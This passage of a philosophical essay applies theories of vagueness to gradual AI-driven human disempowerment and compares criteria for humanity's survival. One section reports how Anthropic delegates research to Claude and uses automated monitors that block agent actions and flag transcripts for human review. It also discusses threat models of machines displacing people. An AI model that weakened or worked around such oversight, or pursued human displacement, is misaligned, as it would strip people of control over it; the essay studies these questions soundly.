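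The scenario assumes that uploading is possible, that separated modules work better than whole minds, and that the resulting systems aren't conscious, all of which are uncertain. Bostrom concedes that mental abilities might work best in bundles of roughly human size, which would leave room for minds like ours. He also considers whether play, art and perhaps consciousness might survive as extravagant displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it because more efficient signals may be available, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. He presents the scenario as a reason to doubt that evolution naturally leads to better things, not as a forecast.

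Even if conscious beings survived, they might own an ever-smaller fraction of the world's wealth, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Bostrom considers this outcome a disaster too, because those beings could have done so much with the rest of that wealth. He also questions whether they could stop their more efficient competitors from taking what they still owned.

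### A measured case of delegation

The AI company Anthropic delegates some of its own research and development to its model, Claude. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted the tasks into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that the AI does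 most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that delegation can advance far faster than the one percentage point per decade in the 101-stage series. But Anthropic's figure covers tasks that people still oversee, while the series counts a decision as delegated only when no human takes part in it. By the series' stricter standard, the share could be close to zero.

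IT之家 reports that automated monitors check the actions of Anthropic's agents before they happen, and that in August these monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Other monitors review work afterwards and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. Anthropic has therefore delegated much of the supervision along with the work, and people look at the cases that the machines rank as most serious. This may work well, since human auditors also check only samples.

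People still make the more important choices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company compares this to a career in which new employees fix bugs that someone else has described, experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. Claude has taken over much of the junior work. One worry, in line with what Kulveit and colleagues say about training, is that the next generation of senior researchers may not learn good judgement if they never do the junior work themselves.

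Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the machines and revise the arrangement. Anthropic's staff can do all of these things, but they may have to give up more to reverse the delegation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, giving up the extra help would slow the pace by about 40%, from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated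 on the pace of progress, as its chief executive has urged. The company could reverse the delegation alone, but it would fall behind its competitors.

Control by Anthropic's staff is also different from control by the public. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. People outside the company can therefore see that delegation is growing quickly, but can see little of how it works.

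### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual decline leave out most of what people would do about it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition.

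Workers have resisted new machines before, which suggests that they may resist AI too. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to follow the same path.

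Jedlička calls one possible outcome a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the AI arrives. Predictions of disempowerment could then turn out false because people reacted to them.

This is a good objection to the prediction of a smooth and uniform decline. It also matters for the sorites problem, because a revolt or a worldwide ban would give the process a date it otherwise lacks. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest.

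Kulveit and colleagues could best reply that resistance depends on the kind of influence that AI erodes. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while automated security forces would make protest less effective. A country that held back on AI might keep its own people in charge, but it could become poorer and weaker than countries that didn't.

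Jedlička's historical cases are also mostly about substitution, where the people who lose out know what they have lost. The Luddites could see the looms that threatened their living. Delegation leaves everyone in their jobs, so there is no obvious machine to attack.

The outcome may depend on when people resist. The 2023 screenwriters' strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers. At stage 80 of the series, when artificial agents fill four-fifths of the positions humans once held, a strike by all the remaining human workers would stop much less work.

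## The little-by-little argument and the theories of vagueness

At any stage of the 101-stage series, someone can argue for carrying on by saying that humans existed ten years ago and almost nothing has changed since, so humans still exist. This argument is hard to fault when used once, but the main theories of vagueness explain in different ways why repeating it a hundred times goes wrong.

### Three forms of the argument

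Let H(*n*) stand for "stage *n* contains humans", where "humans" means beings whom people today would recognize as human. In the series, H(0) is true and H(100) is false by stipulation. The little-by-little argument runs:

1. H(0).
2. For every *n* from 0 to 99, if H(*n*), then H(*n* + 1).
3. Therefore, H(100).

Line 2 is the tolerance premise. One can also write it as 100 separate conditionals ("if stage 0 contains humans, so does stage 1", and so on) and apply them one at a time. Each step uses only modus ponens, the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B".

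Like the heap argument, it also works backwards:

1. Not H(100).
2. For every *n* from 1 to 100, if not H(*n*), then not H(*n* − 1).
3. Therefore, not H(0).

This argument concludes that there are no humans today. Its second line is the tolerance premise in another form, because in classical logic "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". So the premise doesn't favour survival. It implies only that every stage gets the same verdict, and the two arguments differ only in which end of the series they make an assumption about. The philosopher Peter Unger once accepted the negative conclusion for vague terms in general, and held that words such as "child" strictly apply to nothing.

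Most philosophers reject the tolerance premise instead. George Boolos, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* cites, noticed that there is a case against it even without the paradox. Applied to the series, the premise implies that if stage 0 contains humans, so does stage 100, which nobody would believe if someone simply asserted it. But rejecting the premise leads to the line-drawing form:

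1. H(0).
2. Not every stage contains humans.
3. Therefore, there is a stage *n* such that H(*n*) and not H(*n* + 1).

Among the stages without humans, one has the lowest number, and the stage just before it is the last human stage. Both premises are true by stipulation. So it seems that a particular decade separates a world with humans from one without, although hardly anyone believes that one percentage point could make that difference. Intuitionists, who reject some rules of classical logic, deny that "not every step is safe" implies "there is an unsafe step". The other responses mostly try to make the last human stage believable or to explain it away.

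### Epistemicism: a boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists accept that there is a last human stage. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, defended the view that one particular grain makes the difference between a heap and something less, and that we can't know which grain it is. Suppose the last human stage is stage 61. Then "if stage 61 contains humans, so does stage 62" is false and the other 99 conditionals are true, so the tolerance premise fails because of a single exception. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, found the view bizarre but granted that it gives the simplest possible solution, since it leaves classical logic unchanged.

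According to Williamson, someone who knew every fact about stage 61 still couldn't work out that it was the last stage containing humans, because knowledge requires a margin for error. Collins (2018), in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, compares the case to a poker player who believes that the next hand will be a royal flush. If those cards do come, the player was right only by luck, and so didn't know. Similarly, an observer who says that stage 61 contains humans is right only by luck, because they can't reliably distinguish it from stage 62 and would have said the same thing there, where it is false.

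The rule is that if anyone knows that H(*n*), then H(*n* + 1) is true. Since H(62) is false, nobody can know that H(61), so stage 60 is the latest stage at which anyone could know that humans still exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Williamson contends that this rule produces no paradox, although it closely resembles the tolerance premise. If someone knows that stage 40 contains humans, it follows that stage 41 contains them. Reaching stage 42 would require someone to know that stage 41 contains humans, and the rule doesn't imply that anyone does.

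The epistemicist's account explains why nobody could find the boundary if there were one, but *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) objects that it gives no reason to think there is one. The epistemicist can reply that the line-drawing argument gives a reason, since it has true premises and uses a logic that works well everywhere else. This reply is serious, but it is only as strong as the case against changing that logic or the account of truth that goes with it.

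Something must also have put the boundary at stage 61 rather than stage 60. Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to calculate. He adds that where usage is evenly balanced, the word doesn't apply, because falsehood is the default. Collins, following Timothy Endicott, replies that the community of speakers has no sharp boundary. Children with a partial vocabulary and foreigners with some English may or may not belong to it, and counting them differently could change where "human" stops applying. The human series makes this problem worse, because people at stage 60 may use "human" differently from people today. Even if we stipulate that today's usage decides, it remains unclear who counts as a speaker today.

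Another objection is that a hidden boundary is too strange to worry about. Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just crossed the threshold into old age, and it would be just as odd to worry that humanity had ended in the past few hours. Epistemicists reply that someone who bets against each of the 100 steps being the boundary will win 99 times and lose once, so it can't be right to give every step a probability of zero. If the steps were all equally likely, each would have a 1% chance of being the boundary, which people can ignore for a single step but not for all 100. The weakness of this reply is that it assumes one of the bets loses, which is what the critic doubts.

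Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, tries to keep the epistemicist's logic without the sharp line. On this view, every statement about the grey zone is true or false, but the true and false ones are scattered. Stage 55 might contain humans, stage 56 none, and stage 57 humans again. Watson has continuous quantities such as age in mind, and the idea works less well for numbered stages. There are only 101 stages, so one of the human stages must still come last. It is also strange to call the people of stage 57 human when the less altered people of stage 56 are not.

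### Supervaluationism: many permitted boundaries

On another view, the meaning of "human" is incomplete, so there is no hidden boundary to find. People have settled that the word applies at stage 0 and not at stage 100, but they have never settled where in between it stops applying, because they never needed to. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every permitted way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one of them, and otherwise neither.

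Suppose that there are only three permitted ways to make "human" precise, which put the last human stage at 30, 50 or 70.

| Sentence | Boundary at 30 | Boundary at 50 | Boundary at 70 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 20 contains humans | true | true | true | true |
| Stage 40 contains humans | false | true | true | neither |
| Stage 80 contains humans | false | false | false | false |
| If stage 50 contains humans, so does stage 51 | true | false | true | neither |
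| Stage 50 is the last human stage | false | true | false | neither |
| Some stage is the last human stage | true | true | true | true |
| The tolerance premise | false | false | false | false |

(In the fourth row, the boundary at 30 makes the conditional true because classical logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true.)

Of the 100 conditionals, 97 are true and three, those starting from stages 30, 50 and 70, are neither true nor false. Although no conditional is false, the tolerance premise as a whole is false, because each permitted boundary makes one of the conditionals false on that boundary. Similarly, it is true that some stage is the last, but it is not true of any particular stage that it is the last. This time, nobody can know which stage is the last because no answer is true, rather than because we are ignorant of the true one.

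Many people find this hard to accept. The supervaluationist asserts the same sentence as the epistemicist, "there is a last human stage", but denies that there is a sharp boundary. Fine's example of a blob of colour on the border of pink and red helps to explain how. "The blob is pink" isn't true, and neither is "the blob is red", but "the blob is pink or red" is true, because every way of sharpening the two words makes the blob one or the other. "Some stage is the last" works the same way, with more alternatives. This shows that the position is coherent, but it still requires people to accept that a claim that something exists can be true without being true of any particular thing. Some supervaluationists accept this drawback because they think the theory does better overall than its rivals.

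The theory also describes what happens when a law sets a precise boundary for a vague term, such as an age for adulthood. A parliament could declare stage 50 the last human stage without misusing the word "human". But that would be a decision, and a neighbouring country that chose stage 70 would not be mistaken.

### Degrees of truth: a little less true each time

Perhaps "stage *n* contains humans" gradually becomes less true as *n* increases, rather than switching from true to false at some stage. Degree theorists give sentences values from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The simplest assignment for the series gives H(*n*) the value 1 − *n*/100, so H(30) is true to degree 0.7 and H(100) to degree 0.

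A standard rule for conditionals comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If B is at least as true as A, then "if A, then B" is completely true. If B is less true than A, the conditional loses the difference:

value of "if A, then B" = 1 − (value of A − value of B)

The claim about each stage in the series is 0.01 less true than the claim about the stage before, so each of the 100 conditionals has the value 0.99. A general claim is as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise also has the value 0.99. Because the premise is so nearly true, it is understandable that people believe it.

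But the missing hundredths add up. If A has at least the value *a*, and "if A, then B" has the value *c*, then modus ponens guarantees only that B has at least the value *a* + *c* − 1. One step from stage 0 guarantees 0.99, two steps guarantee 0.98, fifty guarantee 0.5, and a hundred guarantee 0, which is no guarantee. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, cites a similar result about probability, that a valid argument from ten premises, each 90% probable, can have a conclusion with a probability of zero. For much the same reason, a careful author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

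There is no last human stage, because it becomes gradually less true that each successive stage is human. Depending on how one defines a valid argument, the little-by-little argument fails either because its conditionals are not quite true or because each use of modus ponens yields a conclusion slightly less true than its premises.

The best-known objection concerns contradictions. At stage 50, "there are humans" and "there are no humans" each have the value 0.5. On the usual rule, a sentence joining two claims with "and" is as true as the less true of them, so "there are humans and there are no humans" is also half true. Fine considered such a sentence plainly false. But in experiments, ordinary speakers have been quite willing to describe borderline cases in contradictory terms. Smith (2017) also complains in *Undead argument* that degree theorists have already answered objections of this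 kind several times.

Dorothy Edgington avoids half-true contradictions by making the degrees combine like probabilities, so that a contradiction always gets 0. But the tolerance premise then gets 0 too, because the series is certain to stop containing humans somewhere. Keefe objects that this leaves the premise's appeal unexplained. People accept the premise because of a general belief that so small a change can't make the difference, not because they have checked a hundred steps and found each nearly true. On Edgington's theory, that general belief is clearly false. Edgington answers that the separate conditionals are basic and that the general claim must be understood through them, but Keefe finds little support for this. Łukasiewicz's rules explain why the premise is tempting and Edgington's rule out half-true contradictions, but neither set of rules does both.

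The exact numbers are another problem, because it is unclear what would make the value at stage 43 exactly 0.57. A single scale also requires any two populations to be comparable in how human they are. One population might have familiar bodies and very strange minds, while another has strange bodies and familiar minds, and there may be no fact about which is more human. This difficulty does not show up in the 101-stage series because all its changes advance together.

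### Contextualism: a boundary that moves

Suppose a historian with records of all 101 stages makes the forced march alone, saying whether each stage contains humans. The historian says yes from stage 0 through stage 57, then no at stage 58. A colleague asks about stage 57 again. It is almost identical to stage 58, so the historian now says no to it, and then to stages 56 and 55, reversing answers given a few minutes earlier.

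Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch from "blue" to "green" along a row of colours, and then go back, would keep calling some patches green that they had called blue on the way out. She confirmed this in an experiment she ran with two psychologists. The switch changes the standard for both neighbouring patches at once, so the speaker never calls one blue and the other green by the same standard.

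Contextualists conclude that the standard changes during the little-by-little argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Kamp, who founded the approach, held that each conditional is true in its own context but that the tolerance premise is false, because no coherent context can contain it. In Raffman's early version, the premise is false but resembles the truth that two neighbouring stages get the same verdict when someone considers them as a pair. Delia Graff Fara, whose theory mixes contextualism and epistemicism, thought that a sharp boundary exists at any given moment but never falls between the stages the speaker is comparing. When someone compares two neighbouring stages, their similarity becomes what matters, and the boundary moves elsewhere.

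This fits the human series rather well. A generation at stage 80 that compares itself with its parents may be right to call itself human by the standard that comparison sets, while a historian comparing it with stage 0 may be right to deny that it is human. They no more contradict each other than two people who say "tomorrow" on different days. So even if every generation sincerely said that humans still exist, that would not show that humans exist at stage 100 by today's standard.

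However, an argument written on paper has no speaker whose standards could shift. Jason Stanley suggested putting the whole series into one sentence: if stage 1 contains humans, then stage 2 does too, and if stage 2 does, then stage 3 does too, and so on. "Humans" occurs only once, so its meaning should stay the same. Raffman answered that in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard for "big" changes even though the word occurs only once. This is a fair point about "big", where the change is easy to hear, but a change is harder to hear in Stanley's sentence. Watson adds that even a jury of ideal speakers with a rigidly fixed context would struggle to agree on the last stage that contains humans.

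Raffman later developed a different theory, in which a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places within a single context. If two people consider ballerinas in order of decreasing age, one may stop using "old" at 33 and the other at 32. Both stopping places are arbitrary, and neither speaker is mistaken.

### The edges of the grey zone

Replacing a sharp boundary with a zone of borderline cases seems to lead to the same problem. Suppose stages 0 to 30 clearly contain humans, stages 71 to 100 clearly don't, and people should start to worry at stage 31, when the borderline cases begin. Little changes between stages 30 and 31, so if stage 30 clearly contains humans, it seems that stage 31 must clearly contain them too. The little-by-little argument then applies to "clearly contains humans" just as it did to "contains humans".

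Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. The problem affects each theory in its own way:

- Supervaluationists need a list of permitted boundaries, and "permitted" is vague. If a boundary at stage 30 is allowed, it is hard to see why one at stage 29 isn't.
- With the simple formula, degree theorists have to say that "there are humans" is already slightly untrue at stage 1, ten years from now. A more believable curve would stay at 1 for a while, but then it needs an exact stage at which it starts to fall. Collins suggests giving degrees of truth to statements about degrees of truth, and so on without end.
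- Contextualists find that "clearly human" shifts with the speaker as much as "human" does.
- Epistemicists have the easiest time, because they can treat the edges of the zone as more hidden boundaries. If the last human stage is 61, nobody can know that humans exist after stage 60. If knowing that one knows requires a margin too, nobody can know that they know it after stage 59, and each further layer of knowledge costs at least one more stage.

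Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless. Fine has since changed his mind about borderline cases in general. In 2020 he published the view that anyone on a forced march has to suspend judgement at some stage, but not at any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which must be somewhere in the tube but isn't fixed to any part of it.

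A new word for the middle stages wouldn't resolve the paradox. Bobzien (2024), in *A Generic Solution to the Sorites Paradox*, observes that the paradox is about blue and not blue, though people often picture the grey area between blue and green as a third colour, such as teal. Likewise, calling the people of stage 50 "transhuman" would leave open whether they are human, and "transhuman" would have two vague edges of its own. Bobzien concludes that nobody can tell exactly where the borderline zone starts or ends, and that it contains cases nobody can identify as borderline.

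### Neither a proof nor an alarm

Bobzien also proposes replacing the tolerance premise with a weaker principle: if stage *n* clearly contains humans, then stage *n* + 1 does not clearly lack them. People could easily confuse this principle with the tolerance premise, which would explain why the premise seems so obvious. But the weaker principle supports only one step of the argument. Stage 0 clearly contains humans, so stage 1 doesn't clearly lack them. The next step would require that stage 1 clearly contains humans, which doesn't follow.

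Bobzien designed the principle to be compatible with epistemicism, supervaluationism and contextualism. A degree theorist could accept it too, since neighbouring stages differ by only 0.01. Whichever theory is right, the fact that each change was too small to end humanity does not establish that humanity is still here at stage 100.

The same principle explains why none of these theories identifies a stage at which to raise an alarm. No stage that clearly contains humans is immediately followed by one that clearly doesn't. An epistemicist believes there is a last human stage but can't identify it, while a supervaluationist can identify several candidates but has no reason to prefer one. For a degree theorist, the degree to which the beings are human falls by the same amount every decade, and a contextualist expects the boundary to have moved by the time anyone looks for it. People who refuse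 to act until someone shows them the step that ends humanity are therefore asking for something no theory of vagueness can provide, even if the series is already far along towards stage 100.

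## What would have to survive: the proposed criteria

Recognition by people today is a loose test of who is human, because it depends on who is looking and what they notice. A survival criterion, a rule stating what must continue for humanity to count as having survived, might be firmer. If a plausible criterion had a sharp limit somewhere between stage 0 and stage 100, the sorites problem would go away. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, but the criteria differ on whether humanity ends in the 101-stage series at all, let alone where.

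### Species and ancestry

The simplest criterion is that humanity survives as long as *Homo sapiens* does. On this view only biological traits matter, so humanity would survive in full even if machines took every position and made every decision, provided human biology stayed the same.

Biologists have never settled what a species is, and *Could there be a superhuman species?* (Oderberg 2014) cites a count of more than twenty rival definitions. The most familiar one groups together organisms that can interbreed. Suppose that people up to 40 stages apart can have fertile children together, but people further apart can't. Stage 0 could then interbreed with stage 40, and stage 40 with stage 80, but not stage 0 with stage 80. So stage 40 would belong to the same species as both stage 0 and stage 80, although those two would be different species. The same puzzle arises with living animals called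 "ring species", such as *Ensatina* salamanders in California and greenish warblers in the Himalayas. These form chains of populations in which neighbours interbreed but those at the ends can't.

A stricter rule would require that people could still have children with people from stage 0, perhaps using frozen eggs or sperm. But fertility would probably decline gradually, with fewer couples able to conceive and more of their children sterile. The last stage at which even one couple succeeded would be a sharp boundary, but it is hard to believe that humanity's survival depends on whether a single couple can conceive.

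Some biologists classify by descent instead, and treat a species as a section of the tree of life between branching points. Everyone in the 101-stage series changes together, so the line never branches, and the people of stage 100 still belong to today's species however much they have changed. A boundary would appear only if some group split off. Descent can also be unclear. A child with one designed gene is obviously its parents' descendant, but a child whose whole genome came from a designer may not be. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, so designers could get from the first case to the second in about 20,000 small steps by replacing one more gene each time.

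Oderberg considers ancestry irrelevant to classification. Chemists classify gold by its structure and behaviour, not by how it formed after the Big Bang, and he sees no reason to treat organisms differently. The exceptions are things that are historical by nature, such as a family line. This exception matters because many people who want humanity to survive want something like the continuation of a family, and a family can survive a great deal of change in its members.

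It is also unclear why losing the species would matter. Greaves writes that if *Homo sapiens* evolved until its successors formed a distinct species, this "would not in and of itself be cause for concern". Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers. The first of these minds were made from scans of human brains, and the minds still have psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would find that future very different from what they usually picture as extinction.

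### Rational animals

Some philosophers think that kinds of living thing don't shade into one another. Oderberg defends Aristotle's definition of the human being as a rational animal. Being rational means being able to form abstract concepts, which makes language, long-term plans and morality possible. Being an animal means having a living body that feeds itself and senses its surroundings. The argument about enhancement is short:

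1. An enhanced human has more rationality or more animality than other people, for example by knowing more or being stronger.
2. No difference of degree can make a difference of species.
3. So an enhanced human is still human, however great the enhancement.

Only a disembodied spirit or God could be both superior to humans and different in kind from them, and technology cannot produce either.

The second step is much stronger than the tolerance premise, because it implies that even an enormous difference of degree doesn't matter. If the people of stage 100 still have reason and living bodies, they are human, and the little-by-little argument reaches a true conclusion. In that case, the series has no boundary because every stage is human.

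This answer implies that a creature whose body is nothing like ours could be human. John Locke thought that a parrot capable of rational conversation would be a person but not a man, and Leibniz agreed that "man" implies something about the shape of the body. Oderberg rejects this and offers the example of Glog, an alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a spherical body of clay. On his view Glog is human, because it makes plans, worries about its problems and could talk to us with the right equipment. If everyone on Earth died and Glog's people arrived a century later, Earth would then have humans again, but nobody who had wanted humanity to survive would feel that it had. Oderberg may be right about what makes an individual human, but the survival of humanity seems to require some link to the people who exist now.

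The view also gives a sharp boundary only if rationality is all or nothing. If the capacity for abstract thought faded by one percentage point at each stage, the essentialist would have to say that at some stage rational parents had children who weren't rational. The reverse must have happened in prehistory, when parents who couldn't think abstractly raised a child who could. Oderberg allows that *Homo habilis*, whose brain was less than half the size of a modern human's, may already have been rational and therefore human. Essentialists can accept both steps, but they have no better way of finding the boundary than an epistemicist does.

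### Intelligence and moral agency

Bostrom's criterion, "Earth-originating intelligent life", requires a mind but not a human body. Ord's version, which Finneron-Burns quotes, extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Ord wants to preserve responsiveness to moral reasons, and he talks about humans only because they are the only beings known to have it.

The people of stage 100 easily satisfy Bostrom's definition if they are still intelligent. The artificial agents that hold every position by then are also part of humanity if they are intelligent and come from Earth. Under this definition, substitution would merely move jobs and offices from some members of humanity to others. Anyone who thinks that people lose something when machines take over needs a different definition to express that loss.

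Bostrom can still call such a future an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys the potential for desirable development. A civilization of clever machines doing nothing worthwhile would qualify. This verdict depends mostly on what counts as "desirable" and very little on what counts as "humanity". Ord's version is more demanding, since a machine that pursued its goals brilliantly but couldn't respond to moral reasons wouldn't count as part of humanity. It is also vaguer, because children become moral agents gradually, and machines might too.

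Finneron-Burns tests these definitions on a world in which uploaded minds or conscious AI systems have replaced all humans. They make discoveries, enjoy culture and have emotions. If only capacities matter, humanity has survived. Finneron-Burns suggests that people who accept this conclusion should perhaps spend less effort on delaying extinction and more on making sure that capable successors are ready, since *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out eventually. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives, humans should engineer their own extinction to free up resources for them.

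Someone can accept a broad definition of humanity without agreeing with Shiller, just as a family can adopt children without gaining a reason to get rid of its older members. But an objection to his plan has to rest on something other than the definition, such as the rights of the people who would be replaced.

### Bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns's own definition is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Three imagined cases support it, each with members of *Homo sapiens* still alive:

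- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** A virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so there is no more complex language, art or science. Dependence on technology might have the same effect.
- **Hell on Earth.** Everyone lives a wretched life, for example because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government.

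Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended in all three. It has also ended in the world of uploaded minds, which has plenty of reason and culture but no human bodies.

In the 101-stage series, this definition depends directly on traits, and indirectly on positions and decisions. If people delegated so much of their thinking that they lost the ability to reason, they would be in the same situation as people in the Stupid Virus case. If machines made all the art and science, people might also stop having a culture of their own. By this definition, humanity could therefore end even in a version of the series where nobody's body changed, whereas the species criterion and Bostrom's definition both rule that out.

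The Stupid Virus is the most convincing of the cases, and Hell on Earth is the least, because misery can be temporary. If a climate disaster made everyone wretched for thirty years and the survivors then recovered, this definition would imply that humanity had ended and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity went through thirty terrible years. In discussing the philosopher Johann Frick, Finneron-Burns asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or part of what makes it valuable. If it is only part of the value, humanity survives Hell on Earth, but in a condition that might not be worth preserving.

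Last Man Standing leads back to the question of how many people make up humanity. Finneron-Burns takes the lack of a clear answer as a sign that what matters is what people can do, not how many there are. But this raises the same problem, because a million people could keep up science and the arts and two could not, and nobody can say how many it would take. "Reason" and "flourishing" also have borderline cases, as does "human body" once people start replacing parts of it.

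The definition also has to explain why bodies matter if machines could do everything else. Finneron-Burns borrows an answer from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter to the universe which species writes symphonies, but we feel a kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this unsatisfying because a feeling of kinship needs further justification before it can guide important choices. Slow change adds another difficulty, since the people of stage 60 would presumably feel kinship with the people of stage 61 and would define "our own kind" by reference to themselves.

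### What are "we"?

People care about the survival of humanity partly because they belong to it. Sauchelli therefore asks what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists say we are living human organisms, while supporters of the psychological approach say we are minds or selves. If machines keep a body alive after its mind has permanently gone, the person still exists according to animalists but not according to the psychological approach.

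The two theories would have different implications on a much larger scale if the environment suddenly deteriorated and people could survive only by replacing their bodies, bit by bit, until nothing biological was left but the upper part of the brain. Their minds would carry on as before. Animalists would have to say that we had gone extinct, even if the procedure worked perfectly. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, in which case they should prefer the psychological approach. Positions and decisions are irrelevant under either theory, because people who had no jobs and decided nothing important would still be organisms with minds.

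Animalism doesn't produce a sharp boundary. On one account that Sauchelli describes, an organism continues to exist as long as its internal organization is sufficiently continuous, and "sufficiently" is vague. Some psychological theories look more precise because they require a certain percentage of mental connections to hold over time. Suppose we apply a 50% requirement to the mental traits in the series. Comparing each stage only with the one before gives 99% every time, so we survive to stage 100. Comparing each stage with stage 0 means that we survive to stage 50 but not to stage 51. That boundary is sharp, but it is there only because somebody chose 50%. With a 40% requirement, we would survive to stage 60.

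Some versions of the psychological approach give memory special importance. Sauchelli points out that, on these versions, an event that broke everybody's chains of memory would be an existential risk even if nobody died. Frick describes a similar world in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks the species survives there but much of what we mean by "humanity" doesn't. The 101-stage series could avoid this kind of loss entirely if each generation taught the next its history.

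Researchers who worry about AI need a definition of "we" that includes our descendants but excludes dangerous AI. One candidate is any biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*, by descent and perhaps also by continuing its culture. This includes a new species that evolves from ours and still enjoys our books. It excludes machines, but also uploaded people, which is what many transhumanists hope to become. Replacing "organism" with "mind" would include uploaded people, but then an AI system with consciousness, memories and plans could count as one of us too. Sauchelli accepts that, on some theories of the mind, a future containing only such systems might not be our extinction. But Sauchelli is not convinced that digital machines can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are, and so doubts that present AI systems qualify.

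The requirement may be a mistake, because dangerous people, including tyrants, are still human. If a conscious AI were one of us and killed everybody else, it would be a murderer but still one of us. People could have every reason to prevent the killing without first proving that the AI was an outsider.

### What the members want

The criteria so far use facts about bodies, minds or ancestry to settle who belongs to humanity. Loo, in *On the Survival of Humanity*, calls such accounts "metaphysics-first" and argues that they can't determine who humanity is, because the answer depends partly on the perspective of its members. Under Loo's "desire-first" account, the desires of putative members help determine both who belongs to a group at a given time and what makes it the same group later. If people have the right kind of desires about humanity's survival, humanity can survive the extinction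 of *Homo sapiens*. Loo doesn't claim that people have those desires, and offers a procedure for reaching an answer rather than an answer.

This approach is more flexible than the others. Delegating decisions could end humanity if people wanted its survival to include humans making their own decisions, but not if they cared only about their descendants' happiness. The approach also suits many ordinary groups. For example, whether a band survives its singer's departure depends partly on what the singer and the remaining members want.

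But desires can change along with everything else. Suppose that at every stage people want "humanity" to cover anyone within 20 stages of them.

| Whose desires decide | Stages that count as humanity |
|---|---|
| People of stage 0 | 0 to 20 |
| People of stage 50 | 30 to 70 |
| People of stage 100 | 80 to 100 |

If the desires of people at stage 0 determine when humanity ends, it ends after stage 20. If each generation decides for itself, humanity never ends, but the people of stage 100 no longer count us as members. Letting every putative member vote would require deciding who the putative members are, which is close to the original question.

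One could give today's people the final say because their group's survival is in doubt, but they disagree with one another. Some transhumanists would happily include digital minds, and many other people would be appalled. Letting each generation decide brings back the problem of the body snatchers, whose contented victims would presumably agree that humanity had survived.

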